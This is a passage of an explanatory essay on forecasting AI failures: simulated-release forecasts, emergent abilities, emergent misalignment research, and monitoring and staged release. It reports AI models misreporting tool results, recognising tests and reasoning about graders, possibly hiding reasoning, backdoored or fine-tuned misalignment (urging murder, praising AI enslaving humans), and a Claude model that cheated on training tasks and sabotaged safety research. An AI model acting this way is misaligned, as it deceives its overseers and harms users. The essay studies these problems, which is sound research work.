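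Their own formal comparison supports this. For GPT-5.4, in 11 of the 20 categories, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change, but it was not significantly better overall (p = 0.66). It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the nine that changed less. Such forecasts are therefore most useful when a new model differs a lot from the old one, but a developer does not know beforehand which categories will change that much.

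The table gives examples of good and bad forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misreporting results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it had indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
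| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for something. The team predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, which was 21 times the forecast rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. When they compared simulations that differed only in whose conversations they started from, the largest discrepancy was a factor of about 2.5. If they are right, better engineering can fix much of the problem, but a developer can measure the mismatch between simulation and product only after release, when the real rate is known.

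Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find new kinds of misbehaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team's automated search of a simulated release would have found it beforehand. However, this was a single, fairly common behaviour, and the team ran the search in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. An automated search may miss a behaviour that occurs only once or twice, so the team assumed that the search would detect a behaviour only after ten cases. On that assumption, the team could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000. By the rule of three, a search that missed nothing would have lowered this limit to about 0.4 in 100,000.

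AI agents are harder to simulate because they read files, run programs and send messages. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems might cause the harm the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' responses instead. This model could use a copy of the code the original agent had worked on and examples of earlier responses, among other aids. A third model then tried to tell real records from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is almost what guessing would give. When the second model worked without the aids, the figure was 11.6%.

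Outsiders can also try the method, using public data. With WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data.

### Models that recognise a test

A count of failures is useful only if the system behaves in the test as it will in use. Unlike a bridge, a language model may notice features that mark a conversation as a test and answer differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It can invalidate the rule of three, because even a million clean answers to recognisable tests are not a sample of what the model does elsewhere. In Pérez-Acle's experiments, an extreme case, short tests failed completely against programs written to defeat them.

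Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

- Another copy of the model read each record and judged whether it came from a test. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, and 5.38% of the real conversations, many of which came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.
- A monitor looked for places where the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. This happened in 1.2% to 26.8% of records from tests of alignment, and in 0.018% of real conversations.
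- A second monitor looked for reasoning about how people or graders would oversee the answer, which the researchers call metagaming. It found this in 62% to 76% of records from the alignment tests, and in 0.12% of real conversations.

All three rates in simulated releases were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. Because the simulation starts from messages that real users wrote, it has few of the features that identify a conversation as a test, such as exam-style questions.

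The first measure shows only that the model could recognise a test when asked, not that it behaved differently in one. The other two are more worrying, and monitors judged that such reasoning influenced the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in simulated releases. Both rely on the model writing down its reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions, which would also make the graders for dishonest behaviour less reliable.

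### Rare failures, new uses and new abilities

A simulation can reveal only failures that occur in its conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. After release, the same failure might happen within days.

Developers can improve these odds by sampling more heavily from conversations that look dangerous and then correcting for the oversampling, or by extrapolating from elicitation probabilities. Both methods help only if there is some warning of the failure. If a model's chance of misbehaving rises smoothly from ordinary requests to dangerous ones, near misses in the sample help developers estimate the risk outside it. A failure that depends on one unusual combination of circumstances may produce no near misses. Littlewood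 and Strigini saw this as a basic difference between software and bridges, which usually fail from too much of some identifiable stress.

A larger sample does not solve the separate problem of new uses. A forecast based on last month's conversations applies only while users keep asking for the same sorts of things. They will ask for other things if a company connects its model to their bank accounts, or if an election is called. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, although other changes to the product may explain part of this.

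Forecasts are weakest when a new model can do something the old one could not. People rarely ask a model for help with tasks at which it always fails, so the old conversations contain few requests that would use the new ability, whether or not it is harmful. If nobody in a simulation asks for a complete cyberattack, the simulation can't show how often the model would carry one out. Williams and colleagues accept that even their proposed methods for rare failures would not be enough here. They recommend other tests that look for such dangers directly, but testers would again have to think of the dangers first.

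Without predicting any individual answer, a developer can usually forecast, within a small factor, how often a model will fabricate facts next month if it resembles the last model and people use it similarly. This kind of forecast does not support a comparable claim about a harm so serious that one case would be too many.

### What would settle how far forecasts extend

The computability theorems don't settle how far failure rates can be known before release, because they concern arbitrary programs. Researchers have to settle it by making forecasts and checking them. Three kinds of evidence would help most.

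The easiest evidence to collect is a longer record of forecasts that developers fix and publish before release, without later changes to the simulation. The useful comparison is with the assumption that failure rates stay the same as in the previous release, and the most informative releases are those that differ sharply from their predecessors. If the simulation consistently beat that assumption across, say, ten such releases from several companies, the result would be hard to dismiss. By the rule of three, sixty independent forecasts in a row within a factor of ten of the observed rate would show with 95% confidence that larger misses happen less than 5% of the time. Twenty categories from one release are not twenty independent forecasts, because a single fault in the simulation can spoil many of them.

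To test a forecast of rare behaviour, somebody would have to predict from a million conversations how often the behaviour will occur in a billion, and then count how often it does. This is possible for language models, as it never was for aircraft, because a popular model reaches a billion conversations quickly. The test is acceptable only for behaviour that does little harm, such as a particular kind of false statement. If the forecast proved accurate, it would still be an assumption that the same curve holds for catastrophic behaviour, though a better supported one.

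Researchers could test forecasts about new uses and abilities without waiting for a release. They could train a model to misbehave only on one rare kind of request, or only when it has a tool that earlier models lacked, and ask a second team to forecast how often it misbehaves without telling them what to look for. Repeating this with failures of different rarity would show where the forecasts stop working. If the second team missed most of the planted failures that never come up in old conversations, a low forecast would be no evidence about new abilities. Finding most of them would make the case for relying on frequencies much stronger.

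## Whether emergent behaviour is unforeseeable or only unforeseen

Researchers often call an ability emergent when a new model has it and its predecessors did not. In the broadest sense, emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that nobody specified and that is not evident from its parts or its training data. Such behaviour may still be discoverable, although people sometimes take "emergent" to mean that nobody could have foreseen it. How hard it is to discover depends on the kind of emergence.

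### Strong and weak emergence

The philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts and the laws that govern them. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. The output of a computer program is not strongly emergent, since anyone with the code, the inputs and enough time could work it out by hand.

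The philosopher Mark Bedau defined a more modest kind of emergence in a 1997 paper, *Weak Emergence*. A property is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the system's starting state, the rules its parts follow and outside influences, but only by simulating the system step by step.

The Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead, provides a simple example. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A pattern of five live cells called the R-pentomino grows and throws off fragments for 1,103 steps before it settles into still and repeating shapes. The only known way to get this number from the rules is to play out the steps.

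Weakly emergent behaviour is foreseeable if someone can run the system before the behaviour matters. Forecasting it takes about as much work as running the system, and the run has to include outside influences, such as whatever a chatbot's users will write.

It is hard to show that a behaviour fits Bedau's definition, because somebody may later find a shortcut. The glider, another five-cell pattern, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. Anyone who knows this can work out where it will be on an otherwise empty grid after four million steps without simulating them. The Game of Life can imitate any computer, so the impossibility theorems rule out a shortcut that works for every pattern, but particular patterns such as the glider can still have one.

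Running a finished model on a query takes little compute, and developers who simulate a release do this on a large scale. But to learn what next year's model will do this way, they would first have to train it. A forecast made before training is finished needs a shortcut, such as extrapolating from smaller models or from the early stages of training.

The result of training can sometimes be estimated without running all of it. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen et al. (2026) found regularities in how reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters, which held across 13 models and 10 training algorithms. They extrapolated the final change from a short early stretch of training, which made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the models' reasoning performance. However, a model produced this way could reason as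 well as a fully trained one and still treat its users differently.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues gave "emergent" a third meaning. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, got almost no arithmetic problems right until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply.

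Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has L digits, the model gets each digit right with probability p, and errors are independent. The chance of getting the whole answer right is then

P(all correct) = pᴸ

The table shows what happens with ten-digit answers.

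| Accuracy per digit | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

As models get larger, their accuracy per digit in arithmetic rises steadily, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates this jump, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will probably get none right on a test of 200 sums. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the models' arithmetic scores improved smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

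Wei and colleagues had mentioned this possibility themselves. It makes some jumps foreseeable, since a developer who tracks accuracy per digit can estimate when whole sums will start to be correct. But accuracy on whole sums still jumps, which matters to anyone who needs the whole sum. Many dangerous abilities also depend on getting everything right. For example, a ten-step cyberattack succeeds only if every step works.

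The developer also has to know which smooth measure to track before the jump happens. Schaeffer and colleagues returned to this problem in 2024 and found that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong answers on offer. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models further on a task and could in some cases predict from the results whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would be able to do it.

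*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025) reviewed the published evidence and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the scaling pattern. The choice of metric explains many surprises, but there is still no reliable shortcut for predicting most abilities.

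### A model seven months ahead of trend

A forecaster can also combine many tests and follow the overall trend. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, describing it as a leap in the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure the ability to exploit known weaknesses, into one index. It then compared Mythos Preview with the straight-line trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

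Extending the line would have led someone to expect this level of skill in about November instead of April. So the kind of ability was foreseeable, but the forecast date would have been wrong by enough to matter to anyone with software to repair. Epoch AI's comparison, made after the model appeared, measures the size of the surprise but does not show how well anyone would have forecast the ability beforehand.

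A known cause may explain part of the surprise. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, sees no break in the trend after accounting for the time elapsed and the developers' renewed ability to make models larger, though that ability was itself effectively a break. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

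Tests of an unfinished model can also mislead. Some benchmark results came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version released to selected organisations in April was much stronger, but several older benchmarks did not show the gap because both models already scored near the maximum.

Epoch AI found it much harder to tell whether Mythos Preview had also improved sharply at finding vulnerabilities. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, so older models might have found many of these vulnerabilities with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Even after a release, researchers may be unable to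 tell whether an ability is new or people have only just started looking for it.

### Emergent misalignment

A trend line is of little use for a kind of behaviour nobody has thought to measure. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly at one narrow task makes it behave badly at many others. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes its discovery and tests of possible causes.

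The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. These were 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The requests did not ask for a flaw, and the answers never mentioned it. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

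The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harmfulness and filtered out incoherent ones. The original model never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model did 20% of the time. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and when a user complained about her husband, it suggested hiring someone to kill him.

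Three control experiments narrowed down the cause:

- A model trained on the same kind of requests, but with secure code in the answers, did not become misaligned in this way.
- Nor did a model trained to comply with harmful requests.
- A model trained on the same insecure code also stayed largely aligned if the user in each example had asked for the flaw, for instance for a class on computer security.

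Since the last model was trained on the same code, the flaws in the code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. Giving a user insecure code looks malicious when it is done secretly and the user is trusting, but not when the user asked for it.

The rate varied a great deal between models:

| Model fine-tuned on insecure code | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
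|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | About 50% |
| GPT-4o | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 4–5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Almost none |

By this measure, the misalignment is also emergent in Wei's sense, because a developer who tried the experiment only on GPT-4o-mini would have had little warning about GPT-4.1. However, other researchers later produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips for extreme sports. A developer could therefore have found the effect in small models first, but only by training them on the right examples.

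Betley and colleagues also produced misalignment without training on code. They instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue almost 15,000 number sequences. Many of its answers included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned a fresh copy on the sequences alone. This copy also gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training examples.

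### How large the effect is

Critics have objected that the highest rates of misaligned answers come from questions the researchers selected. In the first version of the work, released in February 2025, GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers to only 5.7% of a separate set of questions fixed in advance. The rate for one of the controls, a model trained to comply with harmful requests, was 5.2%, so the insecure code had barely more effect on these questions. Critics also point out that some of the higher rates come from questions that resemble the training data, such as those that ask for the answer as Python code.

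This is a good reason to distrust 20% as an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in general. It also weakens the claim that emergent misalignment is quite separate from the effect of training a model to comply with harmful requests. But in a product that millions of people use, 5% would still be a very high rate of malicious advice. Betley and colleagues warn that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

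Critics also question whether the effect is as broad as its name suggests. Going from bad medical advice to bad relationship advice may be a small change, since both answer a request for advice. Researchers who ran the medical experiment reply that recommending the wrong vitamin is very different from recommending murder.

### Whether anyone could have predicted it

Owain Evans, who supervised the research, says in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, that he knows of no theory that had predicted the surprising result. The team also ran what Evans calls a "little survey", asking people to predict the experiment's outcome without telling them that it had been surprising. The respondents did not expect the result.

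An informal survey of this kind is reasonable evidence that the result was not obvious. It is much weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen it, because the respondents had only their own judgement. A developer who had already fine-tuned the model could have asked it some questions, which is a much better method. If 20% of answers are misaligned, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent answers is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Even if only 5.7% are misaligned, the chance of seeing none in 100 is about 0.3%.

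In Bedau's terms, the developer could have foreseen the behaviour with little effort by running the system. Without predicting that training on insecure code would lead the model to praise Nazis, the developer would only have needed to suspect that narrow training might have broad effects and check the model's answers on unrelated subjects.

But this method can fail too. Betley and colleagues trained models to be misaligned only if a particular word appeared in the user's message, and a tester who did not know the word could have asked thousands of questions without seeing anything wrong. Some other models had seemed aligned when asked the original questions but gave misaligned answers when asked to write them as Python code. Testers therefore have to foresee something about the conditions that bring out the behaviour, even if they don't have to foresee the behaviour itself.

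Inspecting the training data may not help either. Evans's team later assembled 90 facts that were harmless individually but together matched Hitler's biography, such as his favourite music. A model trained on them began to answer as Hitler. A reviewer who read the facts one at a time would have had no reason to reject any of them.

### Explaining and preventing the effect

Researchers have since found much of the mechanism. According to Betley and colleagues, a team at OpenAI identified a feature inside a model that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthens this feature, which then activates when users ask about subjects other than code. Other teams found directions in a model's internal activity that raise or lower misalignment, and suppressing them during training substantially reduces the effect.

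Evans offers a possible, partial explanation. An assistant that is malicious about Python code but kind about everything else would be very odd, and a model's training data includes few people like that but many who are bad in general. The model may therefore fit the new examples more easily by becoming a generally bad assistant. Evans adds that weaker models may be less affected because they do not recognise why giving someone secretly insecure code is bad.

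Each of these explanations came after the result, and a plausible explanation can still be wrong. For example, many people had suspected that the effect depended on the training that turns a raw text predictor into a polite assistant. Betley and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a version of Qwen that had not had this training. It became misaligned too, and at a higher rate than the ordinary version. The exact rates are uncertain, because this model answered everything in code and some answers could count either as insecure code or as misalignment. But the result was clear enough to rule out the idea that the effect requires this training.

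Prevention is a stricter test, because researchers have to predict what will change the outcome. The control experiment with the security class suggested that a model generalises less if the context makes the bad behaviour acceptable. In 2025, Daniel Tan and colleagues turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting. They trained the model on examples with an added instruction that asked for the unwanted behaviour, then removed the instruction. Without it, the model was much less likely to show the behaviour.

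Researchers at Anthropic found that the same idea worked in more realistic conditions. They trained a Claude model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it became misaligned in other ways, and it tried to sabotage safety research when the researchers used it on a real codebase. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but did not become broadly misaligned.

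These successes are good evidence that the explanation is at least partly right. They also show how much prevention depends on foresight, because a developer can write such an instruction only after thinking of the behaviour it should excuse.

The explanation has not prevented every later surprise of the same kind. AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. Evans reports that some of Anthropic's were not only willing to help malicious users but somewhat malicious themselves. The company had not intended this, and people there had been using the models without realising it. The problem was discovered after the experiments on insecure code were already well known. It looks like what the persona explanation would predict, but the explanation can help prevent such surprises only if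 somebody applies it to a new model before using that model.

### Predicting what training will reinforce

Some researchers now want to predict what a training method will do before using it. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that had worked with OpenAI to measure reward-seeking, made this its priority in 2026. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* says that tests of existing models can suggest hypotheses but cannot show what the next generation will do.

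In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues ask why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait spread. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as trying to work out what the grader rewards.

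A toy calculation, much simpler than the framework, illustrates the reasoning. Suppose that in 1 attempt in 100 a model uses a trick that works in only one training environment, and in 1 attempt in 10,000 it thinks about the grader, which works in every environment. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the weight of every habit that earns a reward in that round. After 20 rounds in the environment where the trick works, both weights have doubled 20 times, so the trick is still 100 times as common as thinking about the grader.

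Now suppose the developer divides the 20 rounds equally between four environments, each with its own trick. Each trick doubles only five times, but thinking about the grader still doubles 20 times, so it ends up more than 300 times as common as any of the tricks. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post that uses a more careful toy model, reaches a similar hypothesis. In that model, enough variety in the environments can make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start.

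This is a real prediction because it specifies something a developer can change and what should happen as a result. It is also uncomfortable, because developers often vary training to make a model more generally useful. Van der Weij and colleagues report that they verified the framework across different training pipelines and model sizes, which supports its account of how measured traits spread. But a developer using the framework on a new model still has to decide which traits to measure, and might not include one as unexpected as emergent misalignment.

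Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking to grow during the training of OpenAI's o3, because they thought that training on graded outcomes was its main cause. It did grow, but the result is mixed as a test of prediction. Theorists had argued for years that models trained this way might learn to pursue reward, so the behaviour had been foreseen. But earlier work on the same training run had already found that the model reasoned more about its grader as training continued, so a run that nobody had yet examined would have been a better test.

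Researchers may also lack the right concepts. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues that the way people now talk about language models is probably holding back alignment science. He suggests describing models in terms of "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a model that influence its actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. If Betley is right, some surprises may have been hard to foresee because researchers were tracking the wrong things.

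### A record of advance predictions

To find out whether surprises are becoming foreseeable, researchers could start with a larger version of the survey by Evans's team. They could run 50 new fine-tuning experiments, keep the results secret and give forecasters four possible outcomes for each, one of them real. A forecaster who guessed would get about 12 right. One group would know about personas, inoculation and the rest of the recent work, and another only what researchers knew in early 2025. If the first group got 40 right and the second 15, the later theories would have made much of this behaviour foreseeable. If both groups got about 15, the theories would so far only explain results afterwards.

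A multiple-choice test makes forecasting a new model's behaviour too easy, because somebody has already thought of the right answer. A harder test would ask forecasters to list, before a developer trains the model, every kind of behaviour they expect to become noticeably more common. People who had not seen the list would then search the finished model for changes. The most informative measure would be the share of important changes missing from the list. The scoring would also have to penalise false alarms, because otherwise forecasters could succeed by listing everything.

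The number of surprises may be easier to predict than their content. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before. It is approximately

P(new kind) ≈ n₁ / N

where N is the number of observations so far and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a developer has recorded 200 incidents of misbehaviour and 12 kinds have occurred only once, there is about a 6% chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. The developer can then set aside time and staff for new problems without knowing what they will be. Like other forecasts based on past use, the estimate may be far too low for a model with new abilities or a new method of training.

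## What monitoring and intervention can do after release

Being ready for unpredicted problems helps only if staff can notice and stop them before they do harm. If staff could always do this, a designer could safely release a system without knowing how it might fail.

### The timing condition

Somebody, or some device, has to detect the dangerous behaviour, decide what to do about it and act, all before the behaviour causes harm:

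t(detection) + t(decision) + t(action) < t(harm)

The time to harm runs from the moment the system starts to go wrong. The terms on the left match the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that Chin and colleagues describe. Each part can take too long. Sensors may lag behind events, people may be unable to decide, and an intervention may come at the wrong moment.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second, a normal freeway speed, is 100 metres from an obstacle and can slow down by 6 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is v²/2a = 30²/12 = 75 metres, which leaves 25 metres, or about 0.8 seconds, to detect the obstacle and decide to brake. A computer in the car may be fast enough, but a remote supervisor who needs ten seconds to study the camera images is not, because the car would reach the obstacle in 3.3 seconds. A speed limit makes control easier because halving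 the speed cuts the stopping distance to about 19 metres and leaves 5.4 seconds to detect the obstacle and decide.

A software agent that takes 50 actions a minute will take 500 between reviews if a person checks its log every ten minutes. If it goes wrong at a random moment, it will take another 250 actions on average before the next review begins, and 250 more if the reviewer needs five minutes to understand the log. If 20 actions are enough to destroy a database, the agent can do it in 24 seconds. Reviewing the log twice as often would hardly help. Requiring approval for deletions would work better, because a person would have to decide before the harm could happen.

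When harm builds up gradually, even a late intervention is worth making. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. If the losses came at a steady rate, stopping the software after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million.

Detecting and repairing a fault shared by a whole fleet can take weeks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a filing with the American road safety regulator, concerns Waymo software first released on August 20, 2025. On September 22, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo detected this by monitoring its cars on the road. The recall covers software up to the release of November 5, by which time the faulty software had been in use for 11 weeks.

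### A simple controller in reserve

One way to shorten the decision is to leave it to a machine. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers use a complicated controller without predicting everything it will do. It has three parts:

- An advanced controller does the work. It may be too complicated for anyone to verify.
- A simple controller performs less well, but engineers have shown that it can bring the system to safety from a known set of states.
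- A monitor checks the system at short intervals and switches to the simple controller before the system can leave that set.

For the car, the simple controller might do nothing except brake in a straight line. It can stop the car in time if

v²/2a ≤ d

where d is the distance to the obstacle. At 30 metres a second, this means braking at least 75 metres away. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 3 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch at about 78 metres, or slightly earlier if the car might be speeding up.

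This is a counterexample to the claim that designers have to foresee each fault. They still have to foresee the collision, and the monitor has to use the right numbers. On a wet road where the car can brake only half as hard, the stopping distance is 150 metres, so a monitor that switches at 78 metres switches too late. The response also has to be strong enough. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross, but on faster roads they might slow down without stopping.

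The braking rule also does not cover lanes that workers have closed. If a closed lane is empty, d is large and the monitor lets the car drive on.

The designer of a chatbot or a software agent can usually provide a simple fallback, such as refusing to answer or stopping work. Melo and colleagues similarly propose replacing bad outputs with a harmless default. The monitor is harder to build, because no short formula separates dangerous advice from good advice. Developers therefore often use another trained model as the monitor, and that model can also make mistakes.

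### What a monitor has to look for

A monitor needs a description of what to look for, so somebody has to think of the danger first. This is true whether designers write the description as rules, such as "no connections to outside addresses", or train a classifier on examples of dangerous behaviour.

Anomaly detection tries to avoid this by describing normal behaviour and flagging whatever differs from it. For example, a company could record how many files each of its agents opens per minute, calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ (a measure of how much the counts vary), and raise an alarm whenever a count x satisfies

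|x − μ| > 3σ

An alarm that responds to unusual file counts might reveal a fault that nobody had imagined. But the designer still has to choose what to measure, and a fault that does not affect the number of files will go unnoticed. Unusual behaviour is also often harmless. Suppose each agent's files are counted every minute, and the alarm goes off when a count is more than three standard deviations from the average. If the counts follow a bell curve, 0.27% of normal ones will set it off, which for 1,000 agents means almost 4,000 false alarms a day.

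False alarms are a problem for any monitor that looks for something rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it will catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. A company that lets the monitor block actions automatically will interrupt a lot of useful work. If the company sends the alarms to human reviewers instead, the reviewers will spend nearly all their time dismissing false ones.

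Monitoring a program can reveal a violation but cannot prove that none will occur, so the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm.

### People as supervisors

Sterz and colleagues observed that people's minds wander when they supervise a system that rarely needs them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 how people also lose the practice they need for hard cases, because designers automate the routine work and leave them the cases that are too hard to automate.

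Human operators can fail to correct a problem even when they have enough time to intervene. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had more than four minutes before the aircraft hit the water, but they did not recognise that it had stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

Repeated false alarms also make people less likely to believe a real one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the automated monitors the company uses to look for flaws in its models' training tasks, such as letting a model pass by cheating. The monitors correctly flagged some flawed tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. In spring 2026 the company was also producing new tasks faster than it could check them.

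One supervisor can look after many machines only if they need help at different times. If a remote operator is responsible for 20 cars and each needs two minutes of help every hour, the operator has 40 minutes of work, which is manageable. But if a software fault or a storm makes all 20 cars need help at once, the last will wait 38 minutes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules the state adopted in April 2026, which include standards for remote operations staff. Such standards can improve an operator's decisions, but the queue will still be too long unless the company has staff in reserve.

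### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a similar timing problem for whole technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology but cannot foresee why they will need to. By the time its harmful effects are plain, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentioned a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Nobody then could have designed cities to avoid later traffic and pollution, and the roads and suburbs were already built by the time people understood these problems.

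Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake. Designers can follow this advice by releasing a system in stages and making each stage reversible.

Suppose a fault causes harm on one trip in 10,000. A company that starts with a million trips a day can expect 100 harms on the first day. If it starts with 1,000 trips a day, then allows 10,000 and then 100,000, and stops as soon as it notices a harm, it will probably find the fault after a single harm. A staged release therefore reduces the number of harms, but it doesn't make the first one less serious, so it is poor protection against a catastrophe. Each stage also has to last long enough for problems to appear and for somebody to notice them.

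California law requires a manufacturer to test its autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy them (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles in each phase. By the rule of three, even 50,000 miles without a crash are compatible with up to 60 crashes per million miles, about 30 times the rate that human drivers report. The mileage can reveal only frequent problems, so the state also asks for a safety case and requires companies to report data later.

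A stage is easiest to reverse before anyone outside has used the system. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier, changed the tasks and resumed training. After a release, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose parameters it has published for download.

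### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo expanded in stages. Its freeway rides began in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and Police1 reported that the roll-out would be gradual in Los Angeles, where the cars were already common on some city streets. The table draws on the company's recall filing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) and later news reports.

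| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of and responded to closures. |
| May 18 | Seven cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. | Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, recalled 3,871 driving systems, updated their software and began to return to freeways on June 25. |
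| November 5 | Three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. | California barred the cars from its freeways on November 11. |
| November 6 | A car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. | The officers closed the gap. |

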